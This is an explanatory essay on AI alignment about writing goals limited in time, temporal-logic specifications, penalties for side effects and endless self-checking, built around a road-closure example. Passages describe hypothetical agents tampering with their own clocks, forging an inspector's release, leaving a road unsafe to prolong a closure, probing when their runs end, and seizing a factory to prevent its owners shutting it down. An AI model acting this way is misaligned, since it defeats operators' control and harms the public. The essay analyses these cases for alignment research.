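# Limiting an AI Agent's Goals to Temporary Effects, and Penalties for Permanent Side Effects

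## What a temporary goal is and why lasting damage is a separate problem

A temporary goal asks an AI agent for a change in the world that starts and ends at stated times, such as closing a road for one hour, keeping a server offline overnight, or holding a cold room at 4 °C until Friday. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, took an interest in limited goals because they look safer than open-ended ones. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel. By contrast, *Task AGI*, a reference entry on AI systems that carry out set errands, describes a limited task as one that can be "accomplished and done". Whether an agent does finish and stop depends on how someone writes the goal. The state of the world afterward is a separate problem, because a goal can specify exactly what should happen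 during a set period without specifying what should be true after it.

The usual illustration of a goal without limits comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron with water and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, returned to the scene in 2022 in a list of principles for a deliberately limited AI, which he wrote as part of a work of online fiction. He announced the list in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and a reader reposted it as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* (dath ilan is the fictional world). One principle, "taskishness", requires a task to be bounded in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort it needs. Mickey never told the broom how long the cauldron had to stay full, or that a 99.9% probability of its being full would do as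 well as 99.99%. Yudkowsky also applies the principle to the small steps inside the system, which should look for a strategy for five minutes and then give up, and should never run a loop that ends only when some condition comes true.

Mickey's first omission concerns what he wanted, and his second concerns how hard the broom should try to get it. Neither is about the water on the floor.

### Agents, utility and reward

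An agent, in the sense used here, is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines it as a rule, possibly random, that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns the next action. A complete course of events from the first step to the last is a trajectory, and a utility function gives each trajectory a number, higher for better. Since the agent cannot know which trajectory will follow, it multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of a policy π:

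E[U | π] = Σ P(τ | π) · U(τ), summed over all trajectories τ.

An expected utility maximiser picks the policy with the largest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The best-known reason for describing agents this way is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions on how it treats probabilities, then it chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Levine considers it a serious drawback that this model assumes unlimited computing power. The model is therefore an idealisation, but it is still useful because it shows what a goal rewards and what it leaves out.

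Reward differs from utility. It is the score that a training process gives to an agent's behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Levine points out that the trained agent often does not have the reward as its goal, especially once it meets circumstances unlike those of its training. A time limit in the reward therefore does not guarantee a time limit in the goal. But lasting damage is a problem even when the agent has exactly the utility function that its designers wrote down, and the rest of this section deals with that case.

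The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a Stanford talk by Yudkowsky, gives a broom that fills a cauldron a utility function that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The function concerns only one cauldron, but it has no term for a flooded workshop or a person killed along the way, and it sets no limit on the broom's effort. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, traces the unlimited effort to the broom maximizing its expected score. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, can still raise that score by becoming slightly surer.

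Adding a deadline does not solve this problem. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, Mickey asks for a cauldron at least 90% full before 1pm. The goal covers one object and a limited period, and its top score looks easy to reach. The broom still over-fills the cauldron because its camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt, so each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full enough. The entry then changes the decision rule so that any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable, and the broom doesn't have to improve on it. This rule allows the broom to stop but doesn't require it to, and doesn't restrict what it does afterwards. The entry acknowledges that the broom could still "go on to destroy the world after 1pm".

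### Three limits that come apart

People who call a task "limited in time" may mean that the agent works for a limited time, that its goal depends only on what happens during a limited period, or that its effects wear off. A task can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

How long an agent works is the easiest to measure. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) took 222 tasks, removed their time caps, and added a request to work for a full stated period, anywhere from about a minute to 60 hours. It ran a timer that the agent could not access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When asked to spend sixteen times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, which suggests that it mostly took as long as the job needed. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers reviewed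 and could classify, Astra seemed to finish the task and then explicitly slept. An agent's running time is therefore a poor guide to when its goal is complete.

An agent that runs only briefly can still have a long-term goal. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes rearranging a pension fund and then shuts down. Its goal depends on forty years of payments, and the effects of its trades last as long.

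Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, define a goal's temporal scope as the bounded interval over which an agent weighs results. They use "time horizon" for the moment at which someone assesses the outcome. (Elsewhere in AI, the phrase can mean the length of task that a system can handle.) They also tested whether language models respect a time limit stated in a prompt. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, under a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, because its choice depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases.

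Even when an agent's goal is successfully limited to a set period, its activity and the damage it causes may not be. In Arbital's example, nothing after 1pm counts toward the broom's goal, but the broom can keep moving after that, and the workshop floor stays flooded.

How long effects last depends on the world as much as on the agent. A thermostat can run for years with a target that has no end date, but its effects are temporary, because the room will be cold by morning if someone switches it off. Alignment researchers worry more about the opposite case, in which the effects continue after the agent stops. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, imagines a powerful agent that is asked to paint all cars pink and does so with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. An abort button that shut down only the agent would leave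 the machines running, so he requires that the button stop them as well. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2022 post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, drew the same distinction between an agent that, when told to turn off, also shuts down the other systems it has started and one that turns off only itself.

Yudkowsky's list of principles includes a question that distinguishes how far ahead a system plans from how long its effects last: "Does this one-day myopic solution have impacts over the next year?" (A "myopic" system looks only a short way ahead.) A planner that looks one day ahead has no reason to check for later impacts. Yudkowsky would have a separate component answer the question yes or no and raise a flag, and he would keep the answer out of the search for plans.

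### A road closed for one hour

Suppose a city asks an agent to close a road from 14:00 to 15:00. The agent can put out traffic cones and collect them at 15:00, which keeps the road closed for the whole hour with probability 0.98, since a driver may push a cone aside. Or it can pour a concrete barrier across both lanes, which works with probability 0.999 and stays for years.

Let the utility be 1 if the road stays closed for the whole hour and 0 otherwise. The cones then have an expected utility of 0.98 and the concrete 0.999, so the agent pours concrete for a gain of 0.019. It would make the same choice for a far smaller gain. The years the road stays blocked afterwards do not lower the concrete's expected utility, because the utility function gives them no weight. Arbital's threshold rule helps only a little. Both plans exceed the 0.95 threshold, so the agent may use cones, but nothing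 in its goal favours them.

The agent in this example causes damage only as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Soares quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as observing that when an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Here, the others include the state of the road at 15:01 and its state three years later. The agent has no reason to keep the road as the city would like it at those times, and disregarding them lets it make the hour slightly safer.

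The city also cannot simply forbid blocking roads, because that would rule out the job itself. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* informally defines a side effect as any change that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. By that definition, the blocked road becomes a side effect at 15:00, even though the barrier has not moved, because the city ordered the road blocked only until then.

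The natural repair is to put the later time into the goal. Let the utility be 1 only if the road stays closed during the hour and open at every moment after it. Closing the road with concrete would then certainly fail. But the agent could now raise its expected utility by preventing anything that might ever close the road again, including burst water mains, street festivals and repairs that the city itself orders ten years later. It would therefore have a reason to keep running long after the hour is over. Yudkowsky finds the same breadth in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. He argues in the Stanford talk that a machine would have to optimise everything in space and time to obey it. He also cites the worry in Russell's textbook that such a robot would stop people from crossing the street, because the chance of harm is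 never zero.

A compromise date has some of both problems. If the goal counts the road's condition for one year, the agent has a reason to obstruct legitimate roadworks during that year, and weakening the roadbed so that it collapses in the second year doesn't lower its score. Ignoring the time after 15:00 therefore leaves lasting damage out of the score, while counting all of that time removes the limit that made the goal attractive. Many proposals instead keep the goal confined to the hour and subtract an impact penalty for changes that the agent itself causes. In the road example, any penalty above 0.019 for the barrier would make cones the better plan, provided that someone can define what is being penalized.

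Christiano doubts that designers should have to solve this by hand. In his comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 list, he treats an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn to avoid them. No city official would approve the concrete, so on this view nobody needs to write a clause about 15:01. This argument is persuasive for a barrier that anyone can see, but weaker for the collapsing roadbed, where the damage appears long after the approval. It also relies on training to produce an agent that follows people's judgement, and Levine's warning about reward gives reason not to assume that it will.

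## Ways of writing a time limit into a goal

To write a clause about 15:01, the city needs a notation in which goals can mention times. In classical AI planning, a goal describes a set of acceptable states of the world, and a plan succeeds if the world is in one of those states when the plan finishes. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 of them defined success in this way. The matching utility function is

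U(c) = 1 if G is true at end(c), and 0 otherwise.

Here c is a chronicle, meaning a trajectory, G is the goal, and end(c) is the moment the plan finishes. A city can use this function to ask for a road to be closed, but not to ask for it to be closed for only an hour. The agent also decides when end(c) comes, because it decides how long its plan runs.

Formulas in temporal logic are true or false of a whole sequence of states. "Eventually p", written ◇p, holds if p is true now or at some later moment. "Always p", or □p, holds if p is true now and at every later moment. "p until q", or p U q, holds if q comes true at some point and p is true at every moment before that. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which describes a programming language for agents, defines the first two using a weaker *until*, which also holds if q never comes true and p stays true forever. "Always p" is then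 "p until false", since "false" never comes true, and "eventually p" is the denial of "always not p".

None of these operators sets a time limit. Koymans added time limits in 1990 with metric temporal logic, which attaches an interval to *until* and, through it, to the other two. *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints* (2022) gives the example of a robot that must grasp an object between one and two time units from now and keep its camera on until it does. The logic evaluates formulas over a timed word, a sequence in which each entry lists a time and the facts that hold then. *Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2021) distinguishes temporally bounded operators, whose interval has a finite end, from those whose interval runs to infinity.

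The intervals are measured from the moment the agent evaluates the formula, so clock times have to be converted into hours from that moment. If the city orders at noon that the road be closed from 14:00 to 15:00, the goal becomes □(2 ≤ t ≤ 3) closed, where t is the number of hours since the order. If the agent reads the same formula again at 13:00 and restarts the count, it will close the road from 15:00 to 16:00.

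A formula becomes a utility function when trajectories that satisfy it score 1 and all others score 0. Haddawy and Hanks had earlier shown that only two-valued functions like this guarantee that the plan most likely to reach the goal also has the highest expected utility. Some of the functions below instead grade success by time or duration.

| Plain sentence | Formula | Matching utility |
|---|---|---|
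| Closed at 14:00 | ◇(t = 2) closed | 1 if the road is closed at t = 2 |
| Closed from 14:00 to 15:00 | □(2 ≤ t ≤ 3) closed | 1 if it is closed throughout; or the fraction of the hour for which it is closed |
| Closed by 14:00 | ◇(t ≤ 2) closed | 1 if it is closed at any moment up to t = 2; or a score that declines with lateness |
| Closed until the inspector releases it | closed U released | 1 if a release comes and the road is closed at every moment before it |
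| Closed at some time | ◇ closed | 1 if it is ever closed |
| Closed as soon as possible | No single formula; ◇(t ≤ T) closed, for the smallest T | A score that falls as T rises, such as 0.99 to the power of T in minutes |
| Closed once in every 24 hours | □ ◇(t ≤ 24) closed | 1 if no 24-hour stretch lacks a closure; or one point per day with a closure |

In the last row, the 24 hours run from each successive moment that "always" covers.

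### What each condition rewards

Under "closed at 14:00", the agent gains from preparing beforehand but has nothing to gain afterwards, and a closure of one second is enough. Exact instants also cause difficulty for software that checks whether formulas can be satisfied. This question was already known to be undecidable for languages that can express exact delays in continuous time, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, showed that it becomes decidable if only intervals of finite precision, however fine, are allowed, though deciding it takes a great deal of computation. The belief then spread that even the simplest exact constraint would make a temporal logic undecidable. *The Cost of Punctuality*, by Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, describes this belief as widely held "until recently". One order about one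 road is too simple to run into this problem, but a tolerance is still sensible because no crew can close a road at an exact instant.

A window gives the agent something to do during the stated time as well as before it. How long the agent keeps doing it depends on the utility function. Under the all-or-nothing version, a driver who breaks through at 14:10 ruins the score, and the agent has no reason to put the cones back for the remaining fifty minutes. Haddawy and Hanks score such a goal, which they write maintain-over(φ, t_b, t_e), by splitting the window into stretches during which nothing changes and adding up a utility for each:

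U = Σ u(a_k, d_k),

where a_k is the state during stretch k and d_k is its length. If u is simply the share of the hour for which the road is closed, repairing the gap at 14:11 is worth almost as much as preventing it.

Grading also narrows the gap between cones and concrete. Under the all-or-nothing score, concrete (0.999) led the cones (0.98) by 0.019. If a failure of either barrier leaves the road open for five minutes, the graded score gives the cones an expected utility of about 0.9983 and the concrete about 0.9999. The lead shrinks to roughly 0.0016, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to make the agent choose cones, though without any penalty it still pours concrete.

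Taken literally, the goal "closed by 14:00", written ◇(t ≤ 2) closed, is satisfied if the road closes at 12:05 and reopens at 12:06, after which the agent has nothing left to gain. A person who wants the road closed by 14:00 usually wants it still closed at 14:00. A strict deadline also treats closing the road late the same as never closing it, so an agent that misses the deadline has no incentive to keep trying.

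Haddawy and Hanks soften this with weights. They use "deadline", against ordinary usage, for the earliest time d at which having the thing is of value, and they add a horizon h after which achieving it brings no benefit. The utility is

U = Σ k_i · u(a_i), summed from i = d to h,

where a_i is what the agent delivers or has in place at time i, and the weights k_i add up to 1. In their example, a warehouse wants tomatoes from 8 a.m. onward. Each hour up to noon has a weight of 1/10. The weights then fall steadily from 1/13 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight, and everything later counts for nothing. A late agent therefore still has a reason to deliver, though a weaker one each hour. They concede that a fixed horizon leaves out goals whose value fades without ever reaching zero, but they expect that most practical problems have some time after which satisfying the goal no longer matters. That is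 true of the closure. It is not true of the road surface.

Some deadlines are set relative to an event. In *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019), a planetary rover has to take a sample and send the results within 65 time units after it finishes sampling. The rover determines when sampling ends, so if it expects trouble with its transmitter, it can push the deadline back by sampling slowly.

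"Until the inspector releases it" makes the closure's end depend on someone else's action, which the agent may be able to influence. The formula in the table fails if no release ever comes, so the agent gains by obtaining one, whether it finishes the work properly, pesters the inspector or forges the form. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* uses a weaker *until*, which also holds if the event never happens and the condition lasts forever. Under that reading, the agent would fully succeed if it put up a concrete barrier and no release ever came. An early release would still help the agent, because it would shorten the period in which a driver could lower its score. Neither version requires the road to reopen after the release.

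A goal that the road be "closed at some time" has no deadline, so an agent that has done nothing for ten years can still succeed tomorrow. After the agent has closed the road once, it can gain only by becoming more certain that it did.

"As soon as possible" removes the option of waiting, but it rewards haste. Suppose the utility is 0.99 to the power of T, where T is the time taken in minutes. A careful closure that certainly takes ten minutes has a utility of 0.904. The agent prefers a reckless one that takes five minutes and fails completely 4% of the time, because its expected utility is 0.913. Damage done in the rush does not lower the utility unless it slows the agent down. The city could avoid this by specifying an acceptable time, but that turns the goal back into a deadline.

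A recurring goal gives the agent a reason to act in every period, and so a reason to protect its ability to act in the next one. "Once in every calendar day" allows a closure just after midnight on Monday and another just before midnight on Tuesday, nearly 48 hours apart. The formula in the table forbids such a gap, but it has no last day, so the agent never finishes. If the score is all or nothing, the agent has no reason to continue after missing a single day, whereas a point per day gives it a reason to keep working. A goal that lists seven dated closures gives the city a week of them and then ends.

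### Two formulas for one road closure

The city's original order, □(2 ≤ t ≤ 3) closed, contains only a bounded operator. Nothing that happens after 15:00 can change whether the formula is true, so the agent is indifferent to how long the concrete stays.

The longer order, "closed then, and open ever after", needs some care at the boundary. If both parts include the instant t = 3, the road must be closed and open at the same time, and no plan can succeed. The formula has to exclude that instant from the first part:

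□(2 ≤ t < 3) closed ∧ □(t ≥ 3) open,

where ∧ means "and". A real crew would also need a few minutes to collect the cones, so a usable order would start the second part at 15:05.

The second part contains an unbounded operator, so the agent can fail at any moment after 15:00 but can never finish succeeding. Suppose that, whichever barrier the agent used, the road has a 1% chance of being closed in any given year. The road then stays open for a hundred years with probability 0.37, for a thousand with probability 0.00004, and forever with probability zero. Cones and concrete therefore both have an expected utility of zero, and the formula no longer favours the cones. Instead, it favours a plan in which the agent stays to guard the road and keeps reducing the risk. If the agent halves the risk every year, the road stays open forever with probability of about 0.98.

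This problem can go unnoticed in planning software. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum point out that temporal logic assumes endless sequences of states, while a plan produces only a finite one. A common remedy is to assume that the last state repeats forever. Under that convention, a plan that ends at 15:05 with the cones back on the truck satisfies "open ever after", and the agent has no reason to stand guard. The convention also correctly rejects the plan that uses concrete. But because it assumes that nothing changes after the plan ends, a roadbed that the agent has weakened never collapses in the planner's model. An agent that models the future more accurately will predict the collapse, but it will also have a reason to stand guard again.

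A compromise puts an end date on the second part. Let the city require openness only until 18:00:

□(2 ≤ t < 3) closed ∧ □(3 ≤ t ≤ 6) open.

Concrete fails at 15:00 and cones succeed, and the agent stops caring about the road at 18:00. Until then, a 1% chance that the fire brigade will need to close the road makes preventing that closure worth about 0.01 to the agent, roughly half what the concrete was worth under the original order.

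Looser conditions give the agent less reason to control the road, but they are easier to satisfy in unintended ways. "Open at 18:00" allows the concrete to stay until 17:59. "Reopened by 15:30" is satisfied if the road opens for a minute and closes again. The city could instead make an exception for closures that somebody else orders, so that the second part becomes □(3 ≤ t ≤ 6)(open or closed by order). The agent then has no reason to obstruct the fire brigade, but it could leave its own barrier in place if it persuaded an official to order a longer closure.

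Weights do better than any of these. Suppose, following the additive form of Haddawy and Hanks, that the closed hour counts for 0.9 and the share of the next three hours for which the road is open counts for 0.1. The cones now score 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 = 0.982, and the concrete scores 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899. Stopping the fire brigade is worth at most 0.001. The cones score higher whenever the openness term's weight exceeds about 0.019, because the concrete loses that whole term and gains very little on the closed hour.

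The weights still leave out anything that happens after 18:00, and anything other than openness before then. Haddawy and Hanks do include a separate term for what a plan uses up or produces besides its goals, such as fuel, money, and wear on equipment. Charging the agent for the concrete might be enough to rule it out. But a plan that uses few resources and ruins the drains would still pass unless the term included damage to the drains.

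### Whose clock counts

The mathematics gives every state a timestamp, but a working system needs a clock to supply it, and the city's one-hour limit can be measured in at least three ways. One is calendar time, which is what drivers care about. Another is the agent's running time, which excludes any period when the agent is not running, so if operators pause it from 14:20 to 14:40, an hour of running time that began at 14:00 ends at 15:20. Steps are the easiest for software to count, but sixty steps may take an hour on a busy machine and seconds on a fast one. In a formula, "within two units" could refer to any of these measures.

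Current language models are much better at counting turns than at tracking seconds. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, with each message using up time at the rate of human speech. When the agents were told the limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they were also told the seconds remaining at every turn, they reached 97. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, they agreed at least 98% of the time, so they could clearly negotiate. Missing information may not explain the whole gap, however. In follow-up tests, vague cues of urgency sometimes worked better than a numerical countdown, and telling models to estimate the elapsed time helped some and hurt others.

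According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), the difficulty arises because a model observes tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, but does not directly perceive the time that passes while it produces them. Agents can compensate by calling a clock or reading timestamps in their records. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed such cues and asked agents how long a finished run had taken, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1.

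An agent with access to a clock may still use it poorly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines whether agents account for elapsed time when deciding to call a tool, for instance to refresh information that may be out of date. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that agents still fail this test even when given timestamps. An agent that checked the clock at 14:50 and then spent 15 minutes on something else could leave the cones out past 15:00 without detecting that it was late.

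Errors like these are accidental, but an AI might also cause them deliberately. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that credits Carl Shulman, Carlsmith (2022) remarks that any given way of operationalising time may be open to manipulation, and that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. Suppose the goal is to keep the road closed while the agent's clock reads between 14:00 and 15:00. The agent can finish the hour in a minute by moving the clock forward. If the goal is instead to work until the clock reads 15:00, the agent can work indefinitely by stopping the clock. An agent whose goal concerns the actual hour has no such motive, since a false clock would only make it open the road at the wrong time. But designers can score only what they measure, so an agent trained on those scores may learn a goal about the clock reading rather than the actual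 time.

The obvious protection is a clock that the agent cannot tamper with. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept a timer out of their agents' reach by running it in a supervising process outside the container, although the agents could still look up the time from inside. This protects the measurement but doesn't keep the end time secret. The same paper cites a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

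Even an accurate and secure clock measures only duration. Carlsmith observes that a capable system can do a great deal of harm in a short time, and that the safe length of time depends on what the system can do in it. Limiting the number of steps partly corrects for this, because an agent that becomes ten times faster gets no extra steps, but it doesn't help if the agent achieves ten times as much with each step.

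## Disjunctive time conditions and endless checking

An agent can use a clock to tell that its time is up only if its goal has an end time. The goal "closed at some time" has none. It is shorthand for a disjunction, an "or" statement that is true if any one of its parts is true. This disjunction has infinitely many parts, such as closed at 14:00, at 14:01, next Tuesday, or in thirty years.

Suppose the city wants the road closed at some time so that surveyors can measure it. The official who writes the order probably has a quiet morning this month in mind, but closing it at any time would satisfy the goal equally well, so the agent will choose whichever time is easiest. That may be the evening rush hour, when stalled traffic already blocks both lanes. The agent may not even have to act. If floods, accidents and parades close the road with probability 0.001 on any given day, the goal has a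 0.97 probability of being met within ten years.

Without a deadline, an agent loses nothing by waiting, and the procrastination paradox is the extreme case. In an endless series of agents, one per day, each scores 1 if it or any later agent closes the road. Each leaves the job alone if it can prove that a later one will do it, and each trusts its successors' proofs. They all conclude that a later agent will close the road, so it stays open forever. The paradox requires an infinite future, and an agent that might break down next week has a reason to act today. Setting a final day also removes the paradox, because that day's agent has no successor.

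Once the agent has closed the road, or thinks it has, the trouble is that it may never stop making sure.

### A million paperclips and no more

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, doubts that an AI told to make a million paperclips and then stop would actually stop. A reasonable AI, he writes, "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". Like the broom that keeps adding buckets, it can't fully trust its sensors or its memory. Another count may find a mistake it can fix, so counting has a higher expected utility than halting, and this remains true after every recount. This is over-verification, in which the agent spends ever more resources checking that it has achieved its goal. More counting takes more machinery, and Bostrom warns that the AI may keep building it, which he calls infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide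 to that part of the book, uses only ten paperclips in its version of the argument, since the size of the target makes no difference.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. The AI might have an unusual kind of motivation, such as Arbital's rule that an expected score of 0.95 is good enough, or its goal might penalise strategies that affect too much of the world.

The argument only briefly addresses why the AI would recount. The AI's utility depends on the number of paperclips, not on how sure it is of that number, so a recount helps only if a bad result would make the AI change something. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.0004 chance that the total is one short, and its counting machine gives a wrong verdict 1% of the time. If the machine reports a shortfall, the chance that the total is actually short rises to only about 4%. Adding a paperclip would then make a correct total wrong about 96% of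 the time, so the AI should ignore the report, and a single extra count on this machine would not help. If another independent count also reports a shortfall, the chance rises to about 80%, and adding a paperclip makes sense.

So two counts can be worth making even when a single count is not, and a more accurate counting machine may be worth even more. This fits Bostrom's fear about infrastructure better than the idea of an AI counting the same heap forever. The argument also requires that correction remain possible, because checking has no value once nothing the AI does can change its score.

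### What another attempt is worth

The road example is simpler to calculate because closing a closed road does no harm. Suppose the goal is that the road closes at some time, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.98. The agent can't tell which attempts worked. After n attempts, the probability that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.02ⁿ.

| Attempts | Probability of success | Gain from the last attempt | Gain after a cost of 0.001 |
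|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.0196 | 0.0186 |
| 3 | 0.999992 | 0.000392 | −0.000608 |
| 4 | 0.99999984 | 0.00000784 | −0.000992 |

If there is no penalty per attempt, the agent never has a reason to stop, because the gain from another attempt never reaches zero. With a penalty of 0.001 per attempt, it stops after two. A much smaller penalty adds only a few attempts, because each attempt gains the agent a fiftieth as much as the one before. With a penalty of one millionth, the agent stops after four.

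The agent would do better still to look at the road. If a reliable look carries a penalty of 0.0001, and the agent then needs a second attempt only 2% of the time, the average penalty for making sure is about 0.00012 instead of 0.001. A penalty therefore favours checks with small penalties and rules out those with large ones, but it doesn't stop the agent from checking.

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the agent's map shows the wrong road. If it does, every attempt fails, so more attempts can't raise the probability of success above 0.995. A different kind of check, such as a new survey, is worth almost 0.005 to the agent, so a penalty of 0.001 doesn't deter it. An agent that can think of many ways to be wrong will run many kinds of check, until the doubts that remain are smaller than the penalty for removing them.

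All this assumes that the utility function penalizes further attempts. Taking over somebody else's computers doesn't lower an agent's utility unless its designers include a penalty for it. A fixed penalty per attempt also gives the agent a reason to make one enormous attempt, since a hundred crews sent out together count as one. Penalizing resource use, as Haddawy and Hanks do for fuel, money and wear, is harder to get around.

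A deadline, by contrast, limits the number of useful attempts. If each attempt takes twenty minutes and the road must close within the hour, an agent that makes one attempt at a time can fit in three. A fourth would finish late and add exactly zero value, so even an agent that loses nothing by trying has no reason to make it.

### Milk as soon as possible, or within ten minutes

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes the broader idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and improve itself. He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the delivery. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve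 his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because of the time it would take and the probability of failure. Similarly, a recount can be useful to an agent but not worth the effort.

That answer works for any agent with something better to do. People stop checking that they locked the front door because they want to catch a train. But the milk agent has only one goal, so it has nothing else to do after it leaves a carton on the doorstep. It might have bought soy milk or gone to the wrong house, in which case fetching milk now would still be better than never fetching it. So the urgency that kept the agent from hoarding before the delivery doesn't stop it from checking afterwards.

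The value of checking depends on how the score falls with time. If the utility is 0.99 to the power of the minutes taken, as for the hasty road closure, and the agent sees a 0.001 chance that it failed, then finding and fixing the failure twenty minutes after the order is worth about 0.0008. A day after the order it is worth about five ten-billionths. If checking reduced the score by one millionth, the agent would stop within twelve hours, and a plan to turn the planet into computers would take far too long to be worthwhile. But if the customer gives half the marks for getting milk at all and half for speed, a repair is worth at least 0.0005 however late it comes, and the agent again has the incentive to keep checking that Bostrom describes.

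A goal of getting milk within ten minutes removes even the small remaining incentive to keep checking. After the deadline, neither a recount nor another carton can change whether the milk arrived in time. The same applies to an order for a million paperclips today. The order has to limit the quantity as well as the time, because "as many paperclips as possible today" is still open-ended until midnight.

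Bostrom's premise about paperclips also applies to clocks, since a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to the window still being open. Suppose the road agent has made one attempt, which failed with probability 0.02, and sees a 1% chance that its clock is fast and time remains. Another attempt is worth 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0002, and an agent with no penalty for acting would make it. This value shrinks as the days pass, because clocks are often wrong by a minute but hardly ever by a month. It may never reach zero if the agent can suspect that its clock or memory is wholly false. In this example, a penalty of 0.001 for each attempt is enough to stop the agent, so a fixed window works best when combined with a small penalty of this kind.

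A time window also doesn't limit the resources the agent uses before the window closes. An agent that can work in parallel can send fifty crews in the hour, each slightly improving its chances. It can also start using resources as soon as it has the order. If the order is for a million paperclips on a certain day ten years from now, the agent has ten years to build factories and counting machines. "The next ten minutes" is more reassuring because it starts at once and leaves no time to prepare.

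### The same goal every year

There is a case for thinking that a repeated goal is safe, even though it seems to bring the problem back because there is always another year. Suppose an AI has the goal of making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the world's resources to recount this year's batch would slightly reduce the risk of a miscount, but it might also provoke people to fight back or set off some disaster, and either could stop production the next year. Those dangers are more likely than a miscount that thousands of recounts have missed, so the AI should not seize the resources.

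This compares the benefit of one year's recount with the loss of all later years of production. But machines seized this year would also check every later batch. Suppose that seizing them raises each year's chance of an exact total by ε, and that with probability r the attempt fails and ends production for good. Over N years the AI gains roughly εN and loses roughly rN, so N doesn't affect which is larger. The reassuring conclusion still holds if r is larger than ε, which is very likely when the only worry is a miscount.

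Besides miscounts, the AI has to consider the risk that the owners close the factory. Suppose there is a 5% chance at the end of each year that they close it forever, so the AI can expect 20 years of production. Suppose also that the AI could try to take control of the factory, with a 30% chance of failing and making nothing. Success would cut the yearly risk of closure to 1% and raise expected production to 100 years. The attempt is therefore worth 70 expected years, and the AI makes it. If the goal runs for only three years, the same attempt is worth about 2.1 years of production, against 2.9 for leaving the owners in charge. With these figures, taking control is the better choice only if the goal runs for 21 years or more.

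Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave more choices open later. He points out that this isn't the same as a bias towards survival or power, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. The factory example is one such decision.

### Reopening "at 15:00 or when it is safe"

The condition for ending a task can also contain an "or". Suppose the city has the road resurfaced and orders the agent to reopen it at 15:00 or when it is safe. The official may have meant whichever comes first or whichever comes last. Logically, either time satisfies the order, so an agent that scores a point for each minute of closure can let 15:00 pass and wait for the road to become safe. It then has a reason to keep the road unsafe, perhaps by leaving a trench unfilled or oil on the surface, because it can keep the road closed for as long as the road is unsafe.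 An agent that scores points for an open road has a reason to reopen it early, and may declare the surface safe while the tar is still soft.

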